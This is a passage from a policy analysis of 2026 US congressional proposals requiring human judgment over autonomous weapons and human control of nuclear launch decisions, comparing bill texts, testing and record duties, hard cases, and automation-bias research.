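| "funds made available … in Public Law 119-21" | Yes | No |
| "this or any other Act" | Yes | Yes |
| Funds made available to the department "for fiscal year 2027 or any prior fiscal year" | Yes | Yes |

The last phrase comes from section 8097 of the House bill, which sets technical standards for software bought with such funds. The phrase identifies the money by year and department, so a drafter does not need to know which law will provide it. A sponsor could reuse the definition almost unchanged in a clause on autonomous weapons.

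A member cannot normally add the words "any other Act" to a limitation on the House floor. A limitation can only restrict money in the bill, so an amendment with those words is open to a point of order. An amendment limited to "this Act" would be in order, but it would miss 98 percent of the drone money if the full reconciliation request passed. A sponsor who wants the broader wording has to persuade the committee to include it from the start, get a waiver from the Rules Committee or use the NDAA. A direct duty in the NDAA would avoid the coverage problem.

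Even a broadly worded condition can fail if it takes effect after the department has committed the money. By the end of fiscal year 2026, the department had committed $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion in defense funds from the 2025 law, Greenberg Traurig reports. A clause that bars new commitments would apply to at most the remaining $3.9 billion. Forbidding the department to "obligate or expend" the money could also stop payments on existing contracts, but the companies could then claim compensation, and Congress would be paying for weapons it had decided not to field. If a large drone fund passes, its sponsors will want the department to commit the money quickly, so a condition would have to be in force before or soon after the fund becomes law.

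## Writing a requirement for human judgment over force

The members of Congress who proposed rules requiring human judgment over force in 2026 all wanted a person to stay responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. Their texts differ on which weapons they cover, what the responsible person has to do, and who checks the weapon first. None of the texts was law in early December 2026.

The longest is section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's FY2027 NDAA, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on June 15. It would add a section on autonomous weapons and AI to title 10 of the US Code, the permanent law on the armed forces. Liang reports that it largely follows a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. It also takes substantial parts from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by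 Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

Senator Elissa Slotkin had introduced a shorter bill, the AI Guardrails Act, in March. She expected it to go into the committee's starting draft, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand followed on June 2 with a bill that Responsible Statecraft likens to Slotkin's. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on June 8 (U.S. Senate, 2026). In the House, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 17, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

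| Bill | Rule on human judgment | Other safeguards | Duty or funding bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate NDAA (S. 4784), section 1647 | No lethal force by an autonomous weapon without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Two reviews, realistic tests, records where practicable | Duties and bans on use; no funding bar |
| House NDAA (H.R. 8800), committee version | The Pentagon must update its directive and consider many of the same issues | Left mostly to the Pentagon | Duty to revise the directive |
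| HALO Act (S. 4697), Schiff | A designated commander has "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Two reviews, tests with civilians present, records, a rule for lost links | Duties and bans on use |
| AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113), Slotkin | No lethal force without appropriate human judgment "and supervision" | Other uses of AI in autonomous weapons must follow the 2023 directive | Ban on use, with a waiver |
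| Gillibrand bill | Similar limit on autonomous killing | Ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Limits on use |
| Kelly-Subramanyam bill (S. 4682) | Weapons must allow "ultimate human responsibility" | Testing director certifies unsupervised weapons; records | Duties and a ban on uncertified fielding; no funding bar |
| Coons-Reed bill | Largely the same as section 1647 | Largely the same as section 1647 | Duties and bans on use |
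| Beyer bill | "Human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal use | Second source for each target, for five years | Duties; no funding bar |

A breach of section 1647, or of the Kelly or Beyer bill, would not cut off any money, though the Senate committee did withhold funds over AI and software elsewhere in its NDAA. Section 1629 holds back 15 percent of an AI development line called Alpha-1 until officials brief the Armed Services committees on how the department chooses applications for its data platform. Section 1630 holds back 25 percent of another line until a briefing on military pay systems takes place.

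### Which systems the rule covers

Kelly, Beyer and the Senate committee all start from the directive's definition, which uses the words "select and engage". Schiff's bill instead covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by themselves, so a weapon that only finds targets and leaves the choice to a person could count as autonomous. It could then lose the exemption from senior review that the bill gives to semi-autonomous weapons. If Schiff wants to review weapons that choose what to hit, "and" would be safer than "or".

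The definition in section 1647 has the opposite problem. It excludes any weapon that counts as autonomous "solely because it employs autonomous terminal guidance to acquire and track a target class", if an operator designated that class by the time of launch. Terminal guidance steers a weapon in the last part of its flight. The department could argue that all tanks of one model are a target class, and that the section does not apply to a weapon that chooses among them. The directive, however, counts such a weapon as autonomous.

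Section 1647 also has a much narrower exception for terminal guidance toward a target that a person individually designated, where the weapon does not have to discriminate among potential targets. But a weapon that falls outside the definition doesn't need the exception, so the broader clause would make the exception nearly pointless. Replacing "target class" with "individual target or specific target group" would fix this.

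The ten exceptions are also broader than the directive's. A weapon that the directive exempts from senior review must still meet the human-judgment standard and the general testing rules. A weapon on the Senate committee's list is exempt from the policy, the duties and the review, and probably from the testing clause too, which applies only to systems that the policy covers. The directive would still apply to such weapons, but only while the department keeps it. The separate ban on lethal force without human judgment seems to cover even the excepted weapons, because the exceptions do not mention it. The review clause also needs to be corrected, because it cites subsection (c) for the exceptions, which are in subsection (d).

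### What the person must do

The strictest rule would require a person to approve each target before the weapon fires. Section 1647 and the Kelly, Schiff and Slotkin bills do not require this, although some descriptions could lead members of Congress to expect it. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), a press release from Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office, claimed that her bill would ban firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". The bill itself bans lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", and the directive uses most of that phrase for weapons that need no approval for each target. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) gives a similar impression of the Senate committee's clause.

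Slotkin's bill would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow Directive 3000.09 "dated January 25, 2023". If the Pentagon later issued a looser directive, the 2023 version would still bind it on those uses. But the Pentagon also could not adopt an improvement that conflicts with the 2023 text unless Congress changed the law.

In Section 1647, the Senate committee tried to explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. The section provides that the levels for a weapon "shall consist of two levels", which it defines by danger. At Level 1 a malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 the risk is moderate to high. The definition does not state what a commander must know, decide or watch at either level, so an official could assign a drone to Level 2 and still not know how much judgment the law requires.

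The other main phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", comes from Kelly's bill, and section 1647 borrows it almost word for word. It means that a person can understand the context in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop it "when appropriate given system design", and ensure that its use is lawful. A weapon can satisfy this by giving a commander these abilities, even if the commander doesn't use them. Section 1647 adds a firmer duty by requiring personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI.

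Schiff's HALO Act focuses on accountability. It requires a designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed to choosing the target. Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) explains that the level at which a military places a decision determines who is accountable for it. But the HALO Act defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a four-star general who is responsible for thousands of drones and has never heard of the strike. "The officer who authorized the engagement" would be closer to the bill's apparent purpose.

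The Beyer bill's phrase "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" gives the department three options, and the word "or" lets it choose the easiest. A person on the loop provides oversight, so the weapon would not have to wait for approval.

A more useful clause would list the decisions a person must make. It could require whoever authorizes an attack to choose either the specific target or the type of target, the area and the time limit. It could also require that person to review current information about civilians in the area and judge whether the weapon can tell them from its targets. An investigator could later check whether someone made each of these decisions, which is much easier than checking whether a level of judgment was appropriate.

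### What the machine must allow

Supervision and intervention depend on the weapon's design, so the bills regulate that too. Under both Section 1647 and Kelly's bill, operators should be able to supervise the weapon, stop its use of force, and take manual control when an enemy jams it or feeds it false signals. The weapon should also give them enough information about its status and decision logic to understand what it is doing.

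These requirements in section 1647 apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the clauses on supervision, intervention and manual control add "when appropriate given system design". The second qualifier is a serious weakness because a company that builds a munition without a radio link can say that intervention after launch is not appropriate given the design, even though Congress was trying to regulate the design. Another part of the section requires, without either qualifier, that operators keep a means to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The drafters should resolve this inconsistency.

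The HALO Act is stricter. A covered weapon may not expand its own targets, area or time limit without explicit human authorization. It must have clear procedures for shutting down every function and must report its status, including the quality of its data, in real time or close to it. These rules would be hard for a cheap one-way munition to meet, because a continuous link adds cost and gives the enemy something to detect or jam.

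Before prototyping or formal development, section 1647 would also require officials to verify that the design can accommodate different levels of oversight "without requiring redesign". Such a design makes it easier to tighten control after an accident and to loosen it in a war, perhaps with a single software setting.

### Who tests the weapon

The bills rely heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Under section 1647, the director or a designee would have to ensure that every covered system works against an adaptive enemy, whichever acquisition path the program uses. Testers would look for unexpected behavior, check that trained operators understand the controls, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms. The full list of tests would apply to Level 2 weapons, while Level 1 weapons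 would need only those relevant to their functions.

But the director would not decide whether a weapon may proceed. Section 1647 gives that decision to Michael, as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or to anyone the Secretary designates, after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive requires three officials to approve at each stage, including the Under Secretary for Policy, who has no role in the new review. Liang describes the section as codifying the existing review, which is broadly right about its content but misses that fewer officials would have to approve.

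The Senate version is tougher on timing, since the first review would come before prototyping as well as before formal development. Each verification would last three years, and weapons the department had previously exempted would need one unless a new exception covered them. However, a verification would also cover any "substantially similar variant", a term the section does not define. The HALO Act has a better test for a drone whose software changes every few weeks, because it requires a new review when the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ materially from those already approved.

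Kelly's bill forbids fielding an autonomous weapon that can work without human supervision unless the director of the testing office certifies that it allows ultimate human responsibility and has passed tests of safety and reliability. The tests must include attempts to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon, and testers must repeat the tests after a significant software update. The Senate committee adopted Kelly's definition and design list in section 1647 but left out the certification requirement.

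Liang reports that the department has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. The effect would depend on which text became law. Under Kelly's bill, an overworked office could delay new weapons, and its director would come under pressure to sign without enough testing. Under section 1647, Michael or a designee could keep verifying weapons while the tests behind the verifications became less thorough. The director could also delegate more of the work, possibly to testers in the service that wants the weapon.

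The cut was only a request, and the Appropriations committees can refuse it. A sponsor who wants a funding condition could protect the office's budget and make the funding depend on Kelly's certification: "None of the funds authorized to be appropriated by this Act may be used to field a lethal autonomous weapon system until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certifies the results of its operational tests." Congress could then cite an independent official's signature, and the department would have a reason to keep the office staffed.

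### What the weapon must record

Section 1647 and Kelly's bill call for records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions in enough detail for a review after the engagement, but again only to the maximum extent practicable. The HALO Act omits that qualifier and adds the identity of the accountable commander to the records. The Beyer bill has no record-keeping clause, though it requires procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force.

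These clauses do not specify how long the department must keep the records. They also do not deal with munitions that destroy themselves on impact, which would have to transmit their data first. "Decision logic" poorly describes what investigators can get from a neural network, because the network's millions of numerical settings do not explain why it classified a truck as a missile launcher. A drafter should ask for the sensor images, the software version, the system's operating mode and its confidence in the classification, so that engineers can rerun the case.

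The record of the operator's role should show what the operator saw, how long they looked at it, and whether they accepted or rejected the recommendation. A log of approvals without viewing times and rejections can't prove that the operator exercised judgment.

### Five hard cases

All the texts could allow a ship's automatic missile defense. Section 1647 exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks by materiel targets, and the Beyer bill exempts missile defenses and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. Kelly's bill protects interceptors if human supervision remains part of the design. A captain's decision to switch on the automatic mode would probably satisfy Slotkin's bill. The HALO Act waives the senior review unless the engagement zone includes a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure, so a ship's gun that might fire near a harbor city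 would need that review. It is less clear whether a crewed speedboat is a "materiel target" under Section 1647. If the drafters want that exemption to cover only missiles and drones, they should specify "uncrewed" targets.

A commander launches a loitering munition to search for enemy air-defense radars for two hours within a ten-kilometer square. Section 1647 does not cover the munition if the "target class" clause applies. Otherwise, the department needs two reviews and full testing, but it can still argue that the launch decision supplied the human judgment. Kelly's bill would require the testing director's certification if nobody can supervise the munition in flight. The HALO Act would allow the attack if the commander had set the targets, the area and the time, but its requirement for prompt status reports might rule out a munition with no communications link. The Beyer bill is the strictest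 here because, for five years, it would require a commander or operator to verify "any target" with a second source or with data that did not come exclusively from AI, and nobody can do that for a radar the munition has not yet found.

Only the HALO Act has a specific rule for a drone that loses its link. If communications fail, an uncrewed system may not select and engage targets that an authorized operator has not previously selected. It could finish an attack on a tank the operator had chosen but could not look for another. This rule is still ambiguous, because it also mentions "general classes or specific types of targets". If an operator selected "all enemy tanks" before losing contact, the drone might be free to keep finding and attacking tanks. The manual-control clause in section 1647 is little help, since nobody can take manual control without a link. The clause should state what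 the drone does next, such as return, land or circle until the link comes back.

Section 1647 is least clear about software that proposes target lists. It applies to AI that supports the validation of a lethal target or the decision to engage, but it exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", which describes planning software quite well. Congress presumably did not intend the exception to cancel the rule, but it should say so. The risk levels are also wrong for this kind of software. Software reaches Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its mission. The test for software omits danger to civilians, which counts in the test for weapons. Section 1650 of the same Senate bill would help by requiring vendors to cite sources within their AI's output, so that an analyst could see where a proposed target came from.

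The HALO Act's design rules apply to weapon systems that use AI and probably do not cover separate planning software. The Beyer bill covers such software more directly, because it applies to any use of force "involving" an AI-enabled system and requires the second source. However, the bill does not define "artificial intelligence-enabled system", and it should state that the check must happen before the strike.

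**A space-based interceptor with seconds to act.** Once sensors have detected a launch and computers have worked out the missile's path, a person may have little left of the 90 seconds Michael mentioned. The Beyer bill exempts the interceptor as missile defense. Section 1647 exempts it if it is "operator-supervised", which the bill defines as allowing operators to override it. That definition might be met even if operators had too little time to do so. The HALO Act exempts only local defense of installations and crewed platforms, so it would require both senior reviews for this interceptor but would not ban it.

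Here the useful human decision comes earlier, when someone switches the system to automatic during a crisis and limits which launch areas it may fire at. A rule should specify who may make that decision, how long the system may stay on automatic, and how it avoids shooting down an ordinary space launch. Congress could attach this rule to funding for the wider Golden Dome program, which would receive $9.4 billion from Senate appropriators, MeriTalk reports. Section 1533 of the Senate NDAA would already limit some funds until an independent analysis of space-based missile defense is complete.

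### Delay, China and vague words

Opponents of a human-judgment rule worry most about delay. A commander who has to consult a lawyer, an analyst and a second source may lose a mobile launcher that will drive away in three minutes. The bills partly address this by exempting the defensive systems that have the least time to react. For planned attacks, a person can make most of the decisions before launch. The concern is stronger for drones under jamming, because a rule like Schiff's would reward an enemy for cutting the link. The drone could finish its assigned attack but could not attack anything else it found. Supporters have to accept this limitation or allow an exception for tightly bounded areas. The Beyer bill would at least produce some evidence, since it requires a report within a year on how much its rules have prevented or delayed the use of force.

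A related argument is that China will not accept the same limits, so American forces would be slower in a war over Taiwan. If both sides used large swarms, a side that had to approve each target might be overwhelmed. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every shot in every mission, but the bills mostly avoid that requirement. It is a weaker argument against requiring testing and records, because an unreliable swarm does not help the side that owns it. The bills also place few limits on research, and Section 1647 even makes it department policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. González, a commentator quoted in Responsible Statecraft, called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military from using AI.

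The Senate committee has probably conceded too much to these two arguments. Section 1647 ends with a rule that nothing in the section should prevent the lawful use of military capabilities, or their rapid development and deployment "in a national security crisis, miliary [sic] conflict, or war". The rule would not plainly cancel a clear duty, but it gives the department an argument for avoiding duties it finds inconvenient. Congress was still divided over a war with Iran in December 2026, so the department could have used the argument from the first day. The same clause calls the section "temporary in nature until the governed technologies mature", but sets no end date or test of maturity.

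Both officers and critics of the Pentagon object to vague standards. Officers do not know what they must do to comply, and critics think the Pentagon can call almost any arrangement "appropriate". The right level of control varies with the mission, as defenders of the phrase argue, but that supports separate rules for separate missions, such as requiring a specific target for an attack in a city and a bounded area for one at sea. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress in October, called for "robust guardrails" in the final NDAA, but if those guardrails depend on the word "appropriate", the department will decide how robust they are.

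### When approval becomes a formality

Even a clear duty to approve each target may achieve little if operators rely too much on the machine's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured this tendency in students using a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments. The aid was very reliable but sometimes failed. When it missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When it recommended the wrong action, the students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

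Holbrook and colleagues (2024) came closer to the military problem in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, people briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, and had to identify it and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and the participants could change their answers. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in about 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, roughly the level of chance.

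Neither experiment tested trained weapon operators, who might resist bad advice better, or might be busier and resist it less. Holbrook's participants also got only a glimpse of what they were judging, while real analysts can often look again. Deferring to a machine is sensible when it is more accurate than the person, but the random advice never was. Still, the results are a strong reason not to treat a required click as proof of human judgment.

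They also matter for Beyer's second-source rule. The students in the cockpit already had a second source, their instruments, and many ignored it. An operator should therefore have to record what the second source showed before seeing the software's recommendation, or a different person should check that source.

Some of the bills start to address the problem. Under the HALO Act, tests "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject recommendations. Changing "may" to "shall" would make these checks mandatory. Section 1647 and Kelly's bill require regular checks that operators can still identify targets manually. Section 1649 of the Senate NDAA, which Kelly proposed with Republican Senator Tom Cotton, requires research on how AI affects military skills, including overreliance on AI and misplaced confidence in its output. The first report would be due one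 year after enactment, and the results of longer studies would be due after three years.

A statute could also set a measurable standard. Testers would put known errors into realistic target lists and count how many the operators catch. Suppose a list of 200 targets contains 20 mistakes. If operators caught 35 percent of them, as the students did with the aid's wrong recommendations, they would miss 13. If they caught 90 percent, they would miss 2. Congress could withhold fielding money until the testing director certified that operators had reached a stated rate while working at the speed the department expects in combat.

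## Human control over nuclear launch

Several of the 2026 bills on autonomous weapons also contain a clause on nuclear weapons. Congress had already dealt with the subject in section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, which became law in December 2024. That section is only a statement of policy, so the Defense Department could act against it without breaking a prohibition, although some accounts describe it as a guarantee that people will control any nuclear launch.

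AI could take over some steps of a nuclear launch while people keep the rest. Satellites and radars detect missiles, and officers judge whether the alarm is real. The president, who alone can order a nuclear attack, hears from military advisers and chooses a response. He proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order. Launch crews check the order, and then at least two people act on it. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine much less, so the president might have only a few minutes to choose. "Human control" can mean control of the warning, the choice, the order or the launch, and the texts Congress has considered do not all cover the same steps.

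### A funding ban that never left committee

Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) on May 1, 2023. Representative Ted Lieu had introduced the House version on April 26 with support from Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck, according to LegiScan's page on the House bill (2023).

Section 4 of the Senate bill would have banned spending money on the use of an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill defined meaningful human control as control by a person over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. The ban covered funds "otherwise made available for any fiscal year", so it had no end date and would have applied to annual, stopgap and reconciliation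 money.

The ban was weaker on what the department could do with the money, because it forbade only the use of such a system, although its heading refers to deployment. The department could have built a system, tested it and connected it to the missiles without breaking the law. It would have broken the law only by launching, when a spending violation would hardly matter.

The bill also used Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on whether the weapon selects its own targets. Nuclear planners choose many targets years in advance. The department could have classified a system that launched missiles at a fixed list of targets whenever its sensors detected an attack as semi-autonomous, because people had selected the targets and the directive lets software in a semi-autonomous weapon control when it fires. The bill might therefore not have covered the kind of system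 its sponsors had most reason to fear.

The bill's findings show that human control was already executive policy. They quote the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon set out its nuclear strategy and promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and advice. The findings also cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had recommended that the United States publicly affirm its policy and seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

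Neither chamber's committee acted on the proposal, and it expired with that Congress.

### What section 1638 contains

Congress finished the FY2025 NDAA 19 months after Markey introduced his bill. The new text dropped the bill's funding ban, the phrase "meaningful human control" and its definition, and any mention of selecting targets. The advocacy group Encode worked on that text with the offices of both Armed Services committees, according to its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

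AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the section. Its official heading begins "Sense of Congress", and subsection (a) states an opinion without legal force. Congress said AI could improve the security of strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient and so reduce the risk of collateral damage, and model how warheads work. It added that the government must take particular care that AI does not increase the risk of someone compromising the country's "most critical strategic assets".

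In the passage on early warning, Congress mentioned only protecting the warning network against hackers. The section neither endorses nor forbids letting AI judge whether an attack is under way. Encode describes the policy as allowing AI in "early warning capabilities", which goes further than the text. The warning about compromised assets also seems to concern intrusion and sabotage more than machine error.

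Subsection (b) states the policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and lists three ways it could do so. The section does not define "safeguards". In nuclear diplomacy, the word usually refers to inspections that detect the diversion of nuclear material, but here it must mean protections against accidental or unauthorized use.

One way AI could compromise nuclear safeguards is through "the functionality of weapons systems". The phrase presumably covers an AI component that makes a warhead or missile less safe or reliable, for example by letting it arm when it should not. It is so general that an official could apply it to almost any software in the nuclear force, or decide that it adds nothing to existing safety rules.

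Another is "the validation of communications from command authorities", meaning the checks that a launch order is genuine. If these checks fail, crews might accept a forged order or reject a real one. The clause does not forbid using AI for the checks, and using software that detects forgeries better than people do could be one way to comply.

Congress's best-known wording on nuclear launch is "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. A positive action is something a person has to do for the launch to go ahead, such as turning a key. The principle is stricter than having a human on the loop, because it rules out a system that launches missiles unless somebody stops it. But it applies only to carrying out a decision the president has already made, not to how he reaches that decision or what he sees beforehand. The Nuclear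 Posture Review covered both "informing" and "executing" the president's decisions, while Congress included only executing them.

Congress declared that AI should not compromise a principle of requiring human action, but it did not write that a launch shall require human action. It assumed that the principle exists elsewhere, in military procedures that the department can revise.

The section does not restrict funding, so the department may spend money on a system that conflicts with the policy. No official has to certify anything or notify Congress before adding AI to the nuclear command system. The section sets no penalty, names no responsible official and does not define AI. A member of Congress who discovered a breach of the policy could call a hearing or write a stricter law but could not identify a duty that someone had violated.

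### Accounts that overstate it

AGORA's summary says the section "requires" positive human actions to remain intact, but also correctly calls it a declaration of policy, so a reader could take away either version. Encode wrote that the measure "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making and keeps final authorization under human control, which a declaration cannot ensure. Encode also called it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but the Nuclear Posture Review had stated one two years earlier. It would be safer to call section 1638 an early statement of that policy in statute.

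The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* correctly called section 1638 a statement of policy, but also said it directs that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". Those words resemble the 2023 bill and do not appear in section 1638. The mistake is understandable because the two texts had the same general aim, but it could lead a member of Congress to think that the bill's ban had passed and that a new one would be redundant.

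### Why a statement of policy can still matter

The main advantage of section 1638 is that it remains law until Congress changes it, unlike a Nuclear Posture Review or the Biden memorandum on AI that Trump rescinded in June 2026, which a president can revoke alone. An official who wanted to automate a launch would therefore have to explain why the department was acting against a policy that Congress had passed and a president had signed.

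The section may also help people inside the department. An engineer who objects to a design, or a lawyer reviewing a contract, can cite the statute instead of a personal view. This effect depends on people who already want to follow the policy.

It also gave American diplomats something to cite. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the new defense bill's provision to the two leaders' position. The Lima statement partly fulfilled the AI commission's recommendation, at least for China.

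Biden and Xi's statement covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the strongest language in section 1638 covers carrying out that decision. The statement was a political commitment that did not provide for inspections or define human control. Either country could let AI filter the warnings and rank the options, and still claim that a human had made the decision. A binding American law would not solve the verification problem, but it would show that the United States was willing to limit itself.

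A skeptic could answer that Congress agreed to section 1638 because it required no sacrifice. No administration had announced a plan to let software launch missiles, and the section leaves the department free to use AI in warning and planning, where the department is more likely to want it. The history of the text supports this view, since Congress passed the version that restricted nobody and let the funding ban expire.

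Section 3117 of the FY2026 NDAA also deals with AI in the nuclear enterprise, but it concerns research, not who may order or carry out a launch. It lets the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, support outside national security AI programs if those programs pay the full cost and do not interfere with the agency's main mission, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117*.

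### The prohibitions proposed in 2026

The 2026 proposals return to prohibition, but impose it directly instead of through funding bans. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would forbid the department to use AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. In its summary of the bill, her office argues that the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". But a ban on executing a launch would not, by itself, stop a machine from making the decision and leaving a human crew to carry it out.

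The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would forbid the Secretary of Defense to use autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute provides otherwise. The exception changes little, since Congress can always amend its own laws, but it could encourage officials to read a vague later provision as permission. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's FY2027 NDAA includes the ban and extends it to detonation.

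Bloomberg Law reported that the Senate measure "essentially bans" using AI to launch nuclear weapons. This fairly summarizes the measure's purpose, but its text covers the decision to launch and not every step of the launch, so AI could still help send the order or prepare the missile.

Senator Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), is wider. Section 6 forbids the department from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute its launch or detonation. Liang notes that the Senate committee did not adopt the part on targeting. Gillibrand's ban does not mention the decision to launch. Section 4 partly covers that decision with a policy that AI may support analysis and recommendations but may not replace accountable human judgment on the use of force.

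Gillibrand's bill also contradicts itself. Section 3 requires a senior official to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI in writing, and the Armed Services committees to receive 15 days' notice before the first deployment. Its list of these uses includes selecting nuclear targets and executing a launch, which section 6 forbids altogether. A department lawyer could argue that Congress would not have created an approval process for something nobody may approve. The specific ban would probably prevail, but the drafters could remove the argument by replacing that entry on the list with supporting uses of AI in nuclear warning, communications and authentication.

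All these texts bind the Secretary or the department, and none names the president, who makes the launch decision. A president who asked a commercial chatbot whether to retaliate and followed its advice would not clearly violate any of them. A ban on the president's own use of AI might also draw the objection that it interferes with his powers as commander in chief. Congress has a stronger claim to regulate the equipment that the department builds with public money.

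As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these prohibitions.

### Four ways AI could enter the launch process

The table applies the most natural reading of each text to four uses of AI, though several results depend on words that the drafters left undefined. "Allowed" means only that the text itself does not forbid the use.

| Text | Flags an incoming attack | Recommends a response | Authenticates an order | Retaliates automatically |
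|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Funding ban, but fixed targets may escape it |
| Section 1638 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed; policy against weakening validation | Against policy, but not forbidden |
| Slotkin bill | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Gillibrand bill | Allowed; approval may be needed | Unclear if it includes targets | Unclear | Forbidden |
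| Coons-Reed bill and Senate FY2027 text | Probably allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed | Forbidden |

None of the texts clearly forbids an AI system from flagging an incoming attack, although a false alarm could start a nuclear war even if people controlled every later step. On November 9, 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which gave them separate evidence, and found no missiles. An AI system that combined all the sensor data into one warning, with a stated confidence of 97 percent, could remove that check even if everyone kept their role in the process.

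The Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president comes closest to covering this case. Gillibrand's bill would let the Secretary designate warning software as high-consequence, and the software would then need testing, approval and notice. The bill's definition mentions nuclear command, control and communications, but its mandatory list does not, so the Secretary might be free to decide whether to designate the software. A useful rule would require officers to see the raw data from at least two independent types of sensor before reporting an attack to the president.

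**An AI system recommends a response.** The president would see a ranked list of options, perhaps with predictions of how the enemy would react. The 2023 bill would probably not apply, because planning software is not a weapon system and the president would still choose. This arrangement would satisfy Section 1638 as long as people carried out the decision.

The Senate text is harder to apply because it forbids using AI "for" the decision. Read narrowly, this bars a machine from making the decision, but read broadly, it also bars using AI to help the president decide, which could rule out ranked options and even some warnings. Congress should choose between wording such as "to make the decision", which would express the narrow rule, and "to make or recommend the decision", which would express a wider one.

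Gillibrand's ban on using AI to select nuclear targets raises a similar question. If AI proposes 40 targets and the president approves all 40, it is unclear who selected them. Her bill separately lists "target recommendation for lethal operations" among the uses that a senior official may approve, which suggests that recommending a target does not count as selecting it. Under that reading, the ban would prohibit much less than its supporters might expect. This would matter most in a crisis, when a president with five minutes to decide would have little chance to examine each target. The experiments on automation bias described earlier give reason to doubt that the president would catch many errors.

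**An AI system authenticates an order.** The software might compare the president's voice with recordings, or check whether a message to a missile crew is genuine. Section 1638 is the only text that addresses this directly, but its objection is limited to AI that weakens the check. The Senate ban probably does not apply, since the president has already decided. Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bans cover the execution of a launch. An order must be authenticated before a crew executes it, and lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether authentication is part of execution.

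If an AI system wrongly accepted a forged order, it would start a launch that no president chose, even though human crews would still perform positive actions in good faith. A drafter could let AI reject or question an order but forbid crews to accept one based on AI verification alone. The software could still block a genuine order, so crews would also need a way to check a rejected message with a person.

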